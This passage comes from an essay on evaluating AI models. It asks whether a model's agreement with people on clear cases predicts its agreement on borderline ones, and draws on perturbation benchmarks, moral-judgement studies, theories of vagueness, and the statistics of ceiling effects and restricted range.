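| Does a statement support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Whom or what does a passage refer to? (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Apply a passage to a new situation (ROPES) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

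The most striking comparison is on film reviews, where the model was within a point of the human score on the originals but almost ten points away after small edits. People found the edited reviews about as easy as the originals, so they were still clear cases. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power": failing one shows that a model's boundary is wrong near a particular item, but passing one doesn't show that the boundary is right, because nobody can label every possible neighbour.

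Current models have closed much of the gap on film reviews. DeepSeek Flash, one of the models that Wang and Song tested, classified 95.5% of original reviews and 92.0% of edited ones correctly. It got both members of a pair right 87.7% of the time, almost exactly what those two accuracies would produce if the errors were independent (0.955 × 0.920 = 0.879). That comparison matters because ordinary errors alone can produce a low score for whole pairs. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, argued for judging consistency against what an equally accurate model would achieve. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports a perfect score on 416 items about misogynistic language in mixed Hindi and English. However, the model had helped to write those items, and the paper warns against concluding that models have solved the problem.

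Models still make mistakes on edited questions when the original is famous. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited versions, while 100 people averaged 50.5% and 80.5%. Looking for a trick works on the original riddles, so scores on those alone could not show whether the models were reading the question or reacting to its familiar form. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the edited version. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the results probably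 understate what they can do.

Similar failures occur in mathematics. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), several models gave the standard answer to the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle, even though the researchers had altered it to make the opposite answer correct. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changed 279 hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked. Every model's score fell, often because the model still applied the old method.

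Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found something similar in programming. They changed crucial words in 50 problems, for instance replacing "max" with "min", and ran the programs the models wrote against the tests for the original problems. They took failure as a sign that the model had responded to the change, and only 54% of the programs failed. Even that figure may be too high, because a broken program would also have failed. They tested leading models of mid-2025, and the versions designed for reasoning did no better.

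All these experiments used questions with definite answers. They show that a model can do well on familiar cases by a method that fails on slightly different ones. They don't show how often this happens when people disagree about the answer.

### The same verdict on different grounds

If a model's stated reasons showed which rule it was following, we might be able to predict its borderline verdicts without testing it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, August 2026) compared the reasons that people and models gave for moral judgements. The study used 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral questions. Three people from a pool of five judged each scenario, as did seven models. For some types of question, the people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list.

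The three strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority verdict 88.3% to 88.9% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, although a majority verdict is easier to match than one person's.

The reasons matched less well. In the questions about duties and excuses, which the study calls deontology, judges could select several moral principles, such as harm, respect or keeping promises. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. The average overlap between people and models was 0.235. People's most common main reason for judging an excuse was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the strongest models mostly chose "morally wrong" (57.0%).

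In one scenario, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and says they don't have to because they stole the car. Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong.

This difference could matter in later cases. Suppose the driver says the stolen car has an electronic toll pass. Someone who cares only about relevance might accept the excuse, because the pass makes cash unnecessary. Someone who objects to the theft would still reject it. If the driver says they washed the car yesterday, the excuse is irrelevant but harmless, so only someone who cares about relevance has a reason to reject it. The original scenario is like the car or the truck in the vehicle example, because both grounds lead to the same verdict.

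Machidon and colleagues did not test changes of this kind, so we don't know whether the models whose reasons differed most from people's would also disagree with people most on new cases. Gemini and Claude would make a good comparison, since they matched the majority almost equally often but Gemini's reasons were further from the human pattern. In one scenario, a seller claims to deserve good publicity from a customer after selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable and the strongest models did not, apparently because they expected a more formal entitlement. This hints at a link between different reasons and different verdicts, but a single example that the researchers chose for illustration is weak evidence.

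The stated reasons may also have had little to do with the verdicts, and the researchers do not treat them as causes. In another scenario, someone says they need not walk the dog soon because they walked him yesterday. Several models called this excuse morally wrong too, although it involves nothing like theft, so they may have been using "morally wrong" as a general label for a bad excuse. Stated reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared quick answers with answers after extended reasoning. In all five model families, the ethical framework cited changed more often than the verdict. GPT-5.5, for example, changed its framework in 11% of scenarios and its verdict in 6%.

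### Simple rules and human differences

An optimist can reply that most of the 65,536 possible combinations of verdicts are absurd. Nobody expects a model to accept golf carts and canoes but reject helicopters and bicycles for no reason. In Bayes' theorem, this preference for simpler rules is part of P(A)/P(B), the odds before the test. If one simple rule fits hundreds of varied clear cases and its rivals all need arbitrary exceptions, betting on the simple rule is reasonable.

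I find this convincing against contrived rules, but it doesn't settle the choice between the motor rule and the wheels rule, which are about equally simple. A rule that is simple for a person may also not be simple for a language model. Lake and Murphy argued that models relied too much on patterns in text and too little on perception and on the goals people pursue with words. They were writing about much weaker systems, but in the riddle experiment people tended to take questions too literally and models tended to look for tricks, which suggests that people and models still interpret questions differently by default.

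A better reply is that people also agree with each other on clear cases for different reasons. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, the overlap between people and models was only 0.235, but the overlap between two people was only 0.265. Most of the apparent difference between people and models therefore also exists among people. The difference was larger for the main reason for judging an excuse, on which people agreed with each other 63% of the time and with the models 54% of the time.

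Tobia's survey supports the same conclusion. Of the roughly 73 people who judged each object, two rejected the truck and 24 rejected the bicycle. If the same people judged both, at least 22 of those who rejected the bicycle accepted the truck. Even among people, agreement about the truck didn't guarantee agreement about the bicycle, and any rule that definitely includes or excludes the bicycle will match some people's answers and contradict others.

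## The view that borderline cases have no single right answer

On a third view, a model cannot get a borderline case right or wrong. In Tobia's survey, 37 of 73 people called an electric wheelchair a vehicle. A model that classifies it as a non-vehicle agrees with the other 36, and it is hard to say what mistake it has made. Classifying a truck as a non-vehicle, however, would be a mistake about what the word means. So agreement on clear cases measures competence, while agreement on borderline cases measures something more like shared habit. Since borderline cases have no correct answers on this view, a perfect score on trucks and crutches could not predict correct answers about wheelchairs.

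Philosophers call this kind of dispute faultless disagreement. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, give an example with three people. One thinks sports are competitive and game-like, and the other two think sports require physical effort. The first disagrees with the others about chess, and those two may still disagree about whether hiking takes enough effort. All three know what chess and hiking involve, and all three understand the word "sport". The dispute about chess is over which criterion to use, like the one between the motor rule and the wheels rule for vehicles, and the dispute about hiking is over where to set the threshold for effort.

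If neither side is at fault, the majority verdict is a poor standard. One changed vote would have reversed the majority on the wheelchair, so the "right" answer would depend on who happened to take the survey.

The view has a limit, because verdicts that are each permissible can be unusual in combination. Hart's imaginary judge sides with the minority on the toy car, the bicycle and the airplane. If those three answers were unrelated, fewer than 3% of people would give all of them. A model that gave the same three answers might not be wrong about any one object, but we would learn that it uses the word unusually.

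### People who disagree with themselves

The classic evidence comes from McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*. They gave 30 Princeton students 540 pairs of a thing and a category, such as apple and fruit, and asked them twice, about a month apart, whether the thing belonged to the category. Another 24 students rated how typical each thing was of its category. The first group agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed, and often changed their minds, about things of middling typicality, such as bookends as a kind of furniture.

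Verheyen and colleagues report that 17% of answers over the whole list went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions. For borderline items, the textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* reports that up to 22% of answers changed. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that 324 had acceptance rates between 5% and 95%. Typicality ratings predicted about 86% of the variation in acceptance rates across the full set. According to Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, one of the doubtful items was whether an elevator is a vehicle. Many people would guess that an elevator is clearly not a vehicle, which is a reason to survey people before calling a case clear.

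When people change their answers, they limit how well any model can match them. Suppose that someone says yes to a question with probability p each time, regardless of what they said before. The formula for the chance that two people agree then also gives the chance s that this person repeats an answer, s = p² + (1 − p)², and Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, use it in this way. A model can do no better than always give that person's likelier answer. If this matches the person a share m of the time, then s = m² + (1 − m)², and solving for m gives

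m = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

McCloskey and Glucksberg's students repeated 88% of their answers, so m is about 94%. For borderline items, where the students changed 22% of their answers, m is about 87%. These limits are on the high side because they assume that everyone is equally likely to change an answer. If a few people answer at random and the rest always repeat their answers, m falls to s, which is 88% for the whole list and 78% for the borderline items.

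The same reasoning helps with a question that Tobia's survey left open, which is whether an even split comes from two settled camps or from people who could each go either way. Hampton and colleagues had 32 students judge 132 items twice, two weeks apart, answering only yes or no. The students answered no 58% of the time when asked whether chess is a sport. If every student had been equally undecided, about 51% would have repeated their answer, but 83% did. Most of them apparently had a settled view, although some may have remembered their first answer. A model that gave everyone the same answer about chess could match at most 58% of the students' answers, while a model given each student's leaning could match between 83% and 91%.

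Even a fairly settled view can shift. Verheyen and colleagues retested 60 students in Belgium after a month, using 132 items chosen to be mainly borderline. Only eight items drew the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members of their categories, such as goldfish, tennis and hammer. They also used a statistical model to sort the students into groups with different criteria. Between the two sessions, 73% of students moved to a different group for at least one of six categories. So the same person might use something like the motor rule in March and the wheels rule in April. But in any one category, only 12% to 28% of the students who changed an answer also changed groups, so most changes probably came from shifting thresholds or noise.

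### Three accounts of vagueness

Psychologists can count these disagreements without deciding whether either side is right. Philosophers have tried to decide, mainly because of an ancient puzzle called the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. If so, then absurdly, a million grains are not a heap. Three well-known responses to the puzzle have different consequences for scoring a model.

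Epistemicists accept that one particular grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap. On their view, vague words have sharp cut-offs "irrespective of our capacity to locate them" (*Intuitionism and the Sorites Paradox*, 2021). Timothy Williamson, who defended this view in a 1994 book, holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that, on his account, nobody can find the boundary because we do not know everything about how people use the word or how that use determines the boundary. Someone who correctly classifies a case right beside the boundary is also only lucky, because they could not tell it from a case just across it.

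If epistemicism is true, either the 37 people who accepted the wheelchair or the 36 who rejected it are right, but nobody can know which. The larger group is not necessarily right, because usage need not fix a boundary by majority vote. A tester therefore cannot mark a model's answer right or wrong, but could fairly mark the model down for being certain.

According to supervaluationism, which Kit Fine developed in 1975, the meaning of a vague word is incomplete. We could make the word precise in many acceptable ways, and a statement is true only if it is true under all of them. Suppose, to simplify, that the motor rule and the registration rule are both acceptable ways of making "vehicle" precise. A truck on the road is a vehicle under both. An unregistered electric wheelchair is a vehicle under the first but not the second, so "the wheelchair is a vehicle" is neither true nor false. An unqualified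 yes and an unqualified no are then equally wrong, or at least equally unsupported.

However, supervaluationism still allows a tester to grade combinations of answers. "If the blue wheelchair is a vehicle, so is the otherwise identical red one" is true however we make "vehicle" precise. A model that calls the blue wheelchair a vehicle but not the red one has therefore made a mistake, even though neither answer is a mistake by itself.

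Degree theories replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. "The truck is a vehicle" might be true to degree 1 and "the wheelchair is a vehicle" to degree 0.5, and a model would do well if its estimates were close to these. A survey result such as 51% measures how many people accept a sentence, not how true it is. Two people in 73 rejected the truck, but that is no reason to think "the truck is a vehicle" is only 97% true. Typicality ratings don't reliably measure degrees of truth either. In Hampton's reanalysis, students accepted whales as fish less often than the whale's typicality rating predicted, probably because a whale looks like a fish and most people know that it isn't one.

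Critics also object that a degree theory replaces one artificial line with infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry quotes Mark Sainsbury's complaint that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Testers face a practical difficulty because nobody can say whether the wheelchair's degree is 0.5 or 0.6.

### Four ways to score one wheelchair

None of these theories treats a majority of one as the answer. A tester still has to choose some target, and there are at least four candidates: the majority verdict, the spread of people's answers, a statement that the case is unclear, and the verdict of whoever has authority over the rule. Suppose that the city council that banned vehicles from the park has announced that wheelchairs do not count. Four imaginary models would then score as follows on the electric wheelchair:

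| Model's answer | Matches the majority (yes) | Distance from people's spread | Says the case is unclear | Matches the council (no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 100% | 49 points | 0% | 0% |
| Always no | 0% | 51 points | 0% | 100% |
| Yes at random, 51% of the time | 51% | 0 points | 0% | 49% |
| Always "unclear" | 0% | no yes or no to compare | 100% | 0% |

Each model gets a perfect score on one target and does badly on at least one other, so a claim that a model "agrees with people" on borderline cases means little unless we know which target the tester used.

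The majority verdict is easier to defend for the bicycle, which 67% accepted, than for the wheelchair, but using it still means counting a third of respondents as mistaken. Using the spread of answers preserves this disagreement and requires the fewest philosophical assumptions, because it only records what people said.

Saying that the case is unclear fits supervaluationism best. It also fits how people ought to react when they learn that a case is borderline. The Stanford entry argues that if you discover your ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you can no longer claim to know that it is seaworthy. But not everyone accepts that a competent speaker has to recognise borderline cases. The entry cites Diana Raffman's evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange.

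People also seem unreliable at judging which classifications are doubtful, though they seem fairly reliable at judging which facts they don't know. Hampton and colleagues let another 30 students answer "maybe" and told them to say yes or no only when they were confident. This should have made their definite answers more stable, but after adjustment for the extra option, consistency was 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for students who could answer only yes or no. In an earlier experiment, students who were unsure about a category gave the same answer a week later only about half the time, compared with 80% for general knowledge.

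One explanation is that the borderline region itself has blurred edges, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. When people can answer "maybe", they have to place two thresholds instead of one, and both can shift. A near-even split among 73 people is a better reason for a tester to call the wheelchair unclear than any one person's judgment that it is.

The fourth target, the authority's verdict, can settle a case that ordinary usage leaves open or overturn one that seemed clear. Schoolbooks listed Pluto as a planet until 2006, when the International Astronomical Union adopted criteria that excluded it. A model that kept calling Pluto a planet would have agreed with ordinary usage but been wrong under the union's criteria.

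### When somebody has to decide

One objection to the third view is that someone still has to decide borderline cases, even if they have no single right answer. A park keeper has to admit a visitor in a wheelchair or turn them away. Courts have to reach a verdict, as Hart recognised when he held that judges have discretion over penumbral cases, and an AI model has to answer a request or refuse it.

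When someone has to decide a borderline case, there can be reasons to prefer one verdict even if no single classification is correct. Égré points out that a classifier needs a threshold to turn probabilities into verdicts, and that the choice of threshold depends partly on the harms and benefits. Turning away a wheelchair user does much more harm than letting one quiet machine into a park, so the keeper should let the visitor in. Someone who thinks a wheelchair is a vehicle can agree with that decision, so people who split evenly over the word may be nearly unanimous about how to apply the rule, and a model that turned the visitor away would be wrong. This is a serious objection to applying the third view to rules, but not to applying it to questions about what a word means.

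A second objection is that a developer who writes a rule can say what it means. A company that forbids its model to give medical advice can decide whether the traveller's question about a headache falls under the ban. That verdict is a better target than a survey of strangers if the developer already had some view about such cases, but often the developer had none. In 1902 the philosopher Charles Peirce called a statement vague if it is uncertain what the speaker would have said about a case they had not considered, and the reason is that "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". A developer asked about the headache may be making a new decision rather than reporting an old intention, and might decide differently next month, as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students did. A tester could reasonably hold a model to the new decision once the developer has announced it, but could hardly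 count an earlier failure to predict it as an error.

The third objection is that a model can match the spread of people's answers and still treat like cases differently. A model that accepts the wheelchair at random 51% of the time would reproduce the survey perfectly, but it would give two visitors with identical wheelchairs different verdicts about half the time. This would be unfair to the visitors and a mistake even on the supervaluationist account. The model would also imitate people poorly if they are as settled about wheelchairs as Hampton's students were about chess.

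The objection rules out answering at random, but a model can still be tested against the spread of people's answers. Every time someone asks about the wheelchair, a model could estimate that about half of people would call it a vehicle. A tester can compare that estimate with the 51% in the survey, and the model can still give the same verdict to every visitor with the same wheelchair.

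## How much clear cases can reveal: ceiling effects and restricted range

Most tests contain few borderline cases, and testers often publish only a single number, such as the share of all cases on which the model agreed with people. That number can be high with almost any result on the borderline cases, because they make up so little of the test.

### High scores with few borderline cases

Suppose that 5% of the cases in a benchmark are borderline and that a model agrees with people on 97% of the whole. The overall agreement rate is a weighted average,

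S = (1 − b)C + bB

where b is the share of borderline cases, C is the agreement rate on clear cases and B is the agreement rate on borderline ones. Perfect agreement on clear cases and 40% agreement on borderline cases give 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.97. So do 96.8% agreement on clear cases and perfect agreement on borderline ones. A score of 97% therefore fits any borderline agreement rate from 40% to 100%. A score of 99% would raise the minimum to 80%, while a model that scored 95% could have disagreed with people on every borderline case.

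Two people in Tobia's survey would agree 63% of the time on the sixteen more doubtful objects. A model that did equally well on the borderline cases, and perfectly on the rest, would score about 98.2% overall. That is only slightly more than one percentage point above the score of a model that does worse than chance on the borderline cases. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when nearly every judge or model scores close to the maximum.

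Testing more clear cases does not help predict agreement on borderline ones. If a model disagrees with people on a proportion p of clear cases, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 of them, chosen at random, is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A tester who finds no disagreement in 300 clear cases can therefore be 95% confident that the model disagrees with people on at most about 1% of clear cases. Finding none in 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%. Neither limit applies to borderline cases, because the samples contain none. The calculation also assumes 300 separate cases, and 300 makes of truck would be closer to one case repeated.

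A small sample of borderline cases is more useful than clear cases for estimating how often a model agrees with people on borderline ones. If the model agreed on 42 of 60 borderline cases, its overall rate on such cases would probably be between about 58% and 80%.

### Tests that are too easy

Benchmark scores often approach the ceiling as models improve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined how 72 models released after June 2024 answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark designed to be harder than an earlier one. Many of the questions were no longer difficult for these models. The paper also mentions RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive output that by 2023 could not distinguish several versions of GPT but was still widely used after 2024. It proposes that evaluators publish a model's response to every question. Anyone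 with human answers to the same questions could then calculate B directly.

Some tests are easy because of how their makers choose the questions. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested nine publicly downloadable models on 2,228 science questions. It called a question trivial if at least 95% of the models' answers to it were correct, and its figures for each topic imply that about 70% of the questions were trivial. At both school levels, the three best models scored 97% or 98% on their first attempt. The weakest scored about 80%, so the test separated weak models from strong ones but could hardly rank the strong ones.

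Three models, one of which later took the test, first checked every question and its answer. The researchers dropped the 89 questions on which these judges disagreed. This is sensible in school science, where disagreement often means that the question is faulty. But the same procedure applied to the word "vehicle" would remove borderline cases such as the canoe and the wheelchair and keep clear ones such as the truck.

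*Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) described the same problem earlier in image classifiers. It compared 11 very different networks on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. All or nearly all of the networks classified 46.0% of the photographs correctly (the "trivial" ones) and 11.5% incorrectly (the "impossible" ones). Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal much about how the networks differed. On the full set, the networks' errors overlapped far more than chance would produce, even when their designs had little in common. Without the trivial and impossible photographs, the overlap beyond chance, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, fell close to zero for many pairs of networks.

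The method itself caused part of that fall. If someone compares only two networks and removes every photograph on which both are right or both are wrong, the two will disagree about everything that remains. With 11 networks the effect is weaker but still reduces agreement. Meding and colleagues correctly reply that any two networks could still have agreed on the remaining photographs, but the selection made agreement less likely. Researchers testing borderline cases can avoid this problem by choosing cases based on people's disagreement, before any model has answered. Schroeder and colleagues' study shows that a test can be uninformative in the same way for language models. It does not show how different the models would look on a better test, because the comparison was not repeated without the trivial questions.

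### How the choice of cases changes a correlation

Researchers who collect ratings instead of yes or no verdicts usually report a correlation. This avoids some of the problems with agreement rates, but a correlation depends heavily on how widely the chosen cases are spread. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range.

The one-scale model shows why. Let r be the correlation between the two placements across all cases (ρ in the earlier formula), and suppose that a tester selects cases by where the person places them, so that their standard deviation is u times that of the full range. The multiplier r and the noise, with its variance of 1 − r², stay the same, so the variance of the language model's placements becomes r²u² + 1 − r². A correlation equals the multiplier times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the correlation among the selected cases is

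r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the correlation among borderline cases is 0.27 / √0.2629, or 0.53. The language model's errors are the same size on borderline cases as on clear ones, but they are large compared with the small differences between borderline cases.

Selecting extreme cases has the opposite effect. With r = 0.5 and u = 1.6, the correlation rises to 0.8 / √1.39, or 0.68. The table applies the formula to four ways of choosing cases from a bell curve:

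| Cases in the test | u | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Clear yes and clear no (more than 1 from the threshold, either side) | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Clear yes only (more than 1 above the threshold) | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Borderline only (within about 0.5 of the threshold) | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

A benchmark of trucks and crutches therefore inflates the correlation, while one of only trucks, buses and cars deflates it. The table shows a correlation of 0.68 for two language models. The first model's judgments are only loosely related to the person's, but it was tested on both extremes. The second model's judgments follow the person's closely, but it was tested only on clear vehicles. Someone who knew the correlation but not which cases were used could not tell the two models apart.

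Ratings of real material can bunch together in the same way. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language model and 16 human experts scored answers to business questions from 1 to 5. Where both gave scores close to the maximum, the scores varied little, so there was little basis for comparing how the model and the experts ranked the answers. A weak correlation in such a case is poor evidence that they disagree.

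Averaging ratings also affects correlations. In the same study, the typical correlation between two experts was only about 0.16, but the model's correlation with the experts' average was about 0.72. Averaging 16 ratings cancels much of the noise in each, so it is easier to correlate with the average than with any one expert. The 0.16 is therefore too low a human baseline for judging the 0.72.

### A correlation of 0.95 on moral judgements

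The best-known correlation of this kind comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which compared GPT-3.5's moral judgements with people's. GPT-3.5 rated 464 short scenarios from five earlier studies on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The scenarios included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

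The ratings of individual scenarios, which the researchers put online, reproduce that figure. They also make it possible to calculate how much of it comes from the range of scenarios, which the article does not report. The next table groups the scenarios by people's average rating and compares the actual correlation in each group with what the range formula gives, starting from 0.95:

| Scenarios | Number | Actual correlation | Range formula |
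|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (below −1) | 254 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Roughly neutral (−1 to 1) | 91 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Good (above 1) | 119 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All | 464 | 0.95 | |

Much of the 0.95 correlation comes from the wide differences between bad, neutral and good acts. A judge who sorted every scenario correctly into these three groups but made no further distinctions would rate yelling at a server as exactly as bad as attempted rape. That judge's ratings would still correlate with people's at 0.96, slightly higher than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 did make finer distinctions, as the correlations within the groups show, but it could have reached 0.95 without them.

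A few large disagreements also make little difference to a correlation across 464 scenarios. People gave a mildly positive rating (1.03) to a soldier who deliberately wounded a fleeing enemy instead of killing him, but GPT-3.5's rating was negative (−2.45). People gave a negative rating (−1.8) to a coach who celebrated with the opposing team after it won, but GPT-3.5's rating was positive (2.45). Dillion and colleagues noticed examples like these and suggested that models may diverge from people where moral intuitions compete. They called their result "just one anecdote" and made no strong claim about how human-like such models are.

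The correlation of 0.81 for neutral scenarios is weak evidence of agreement on borderline cases, because most of these scenarios are clear cases of acts with little moral importance, such as ordering a favourite dish or eating dessert first. An average rating near zero can mean that everyone finds an act neutral, or that half of people approve and half disapprove. Telling these apart requires the spread of individual ratings, but the correlation uses only the averages.

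Ratings can also correlate highly and still differ. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared two OpenAI models, including the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion's team had used, with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. One model used only nine different scores, whereas the human averages took 57 different values. Stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't change a correlation, and giving neighbouring cases the same score lowers it only a little.

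### What happened when researchers changed the wording

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the same scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. Cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios and had four models rate both:

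| Model | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, did no better than ordinary Llama.

The 30 original scenarios were even more extreme than the full set of 464. People's average rating of each was at least 1.9 points from neutral. Sixteen were clearly good and 14 clearly bad, so a judge who only separated the two groups would have had a very high correlation with people's ratings. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.99 over all 30, but only about 0.56 among the bad scenarios and −0.1 among the good ones. These last two figures are rough because each group is so small, but the 0.99 clearly came almost entirely from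 the gap between good and bad.

Rewording reduced the standard deviation of people's average ratings from 2.9 to 1.3, which makes u about 0.45. By the range formula, this narrowing alone would reduce GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.97 to 0.87. The actual correlation was 0.46, so the narrower range accounts for only about a fifth of the fall. Chance variation in the human averages explains even less, because nearly 190 people rated each version.

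The correlations fell mostly because the models' ratings barely changed when the meaning did. People's average ratings changed by 2.2 points per scenario, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4. People condemned shaming the elder (−2.9) but saw little wrong with shaving him (0.5), whereas GPT-4o-mini rated the two −3.9 and −3.8. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. That seems largely right for these four models, which are now several generations old, although Llama's and Centaur's ratings changed by more than a point on average and their correlations fell less.

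The experiment is weaker evidence about borderline cases. The rewording did make the scenarios more doubtful, since people disagreed more about them (the typical standard deviation of individual ratings rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 points). But it also made many of them strange (in one, a person helps a neighbour paint his dog), and a model can misread a strange scenario, for example by overlooking the difference between "shaming" and "shaving". We cannot tell from the lower correlation how the models would have rated doubtful acts they had read correctly. To find out, researchers would need scenarios that divide people but use ordinary language, and, for comparison, clear scenarios with wording as unexpected as in this experiment.

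### Correcting for the range

If a tester knows how the choice of cases has changed the spread, the range formula can be run backwards. The psychologist Robert Thorndike set out the standard correction in *Personnel Selection* (1949):

r = (r′/u) / √(1 − r′² + r′²/u²)

For a correlation of 0.53 among cases with u = 0.3, this formula returns the original 0.90. A tester can also use it to estimate the correlation on borderline cases from the correlation on clear ones, using the ratio between their spreads. In the earlier table, a correlation of 0.96 on clear yes and clear no cases corresponds to 0.53 on borderline cases.

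This works only under fairly strict assumptions. The relationship between the two sets of placements must be a straight line, and the scatter around that line must be equally wide everywhere. The tester must have selected cases by the variable whose spread appears in the formula, and must know that spread in both the sample and the full range.

The moral ratings show what happens when the first two assumptions fail. For good acts, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.64, close to the actual 0.70. For neutral acts, it predicted 0.52, far below the actual 0.81. When people's rating of a neutral act rose by one point, GPT-3.5's rose by about 2.6 points, compared with about 1 point for good acts. GPT-3.5 rated forgetting a passport as mildly wrong and winning a weightlifting contest as distinctly good, while people rated both close to zero. GPT-3.5 exaggerated the differences between neutral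 acts but kept them in the right order, which raised the correlation. For bad acts, the formula's prediction was too high, at 0.68 compared with an actual 0.50.

Personnel psychologists have long disputed the remaining assumptions. An employer wants to know how well a test predicts job performance among all applicants, but has performance records only for the people it hired. If it hired the highest scorers, the sample is missing much of the range of scores and the correction makes sense. In many studies, however, researchers give the test to existing staff, whom the employer chose in some other way.

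Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that earlier reviews had applied large corrections for restricted range to studies of existing staff, whose range of scores had probably narrowed very little. For example, suppose an employer hired the top quarter of applicants by interview, and interview scores correlate at 0.5 with a new test. The staff would still have about 90% of the applicants' spread on that test. If the test correlates at 0.30 with the staff's job performance, the proper correction raises this to 0.33. A reviewer who assumed that the staff had only two thirds of the applicants' spread would report 0.43.

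The revised estimates were much lower for some methods. For tests of cognitive ability, the estimated correlation with job performance fell from a long-accepted 0.51 to 0.31. Oh, Le and Roth replied in 2023 that the range among existing staff can narrow substantially, so leaving out the correction would underestimate how well the tests predict performance. Both sides accept Thorndike's algebra but disagree about the value of u, which many of the original studies never measured.

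A developer who tried to predict borderline agreement from clear cases would be in a worse position than the personnel researchers. The researchers had a continuous range of scores among the people hired, so they could at least check whether the relationship looked straight within that range. The developer couldn't make the same check with a benchmark of clear yes and clear no cases, because it has two clusters with nothing between them, and a straight line will fit almost any two clusters.

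The result would also be very sensitive to small errors in the measured correlation. With the spreads in the earlier table, a correlation of 0.95 on clear yes and clear no cases implies 0.50 on borderline cases, 0.97 implies 0.60 and 0.99 implies 0.80. With only 30 cases, a measured correlation of 0.97 has a margin of error from roughly 0.94 to 0.99, so the implied correlation on borderline cases could be anything from about 0.45 to 0.74, even if every assumption held.

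If the assumptions fail, the true correlation could lie outside that interval. A model might place clear cases such as trucks and crutches much as people do, but place borderline cases such as canoes and wheelchairs at random. Its correlation on the clear cases could be 0.96, the same as for a model that meets the assumptions. The formula would give both models a correlation of 0.53 on the borderline cases, but the first model's actual correlation would be zero.

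## Whether people and models find the same cases hard

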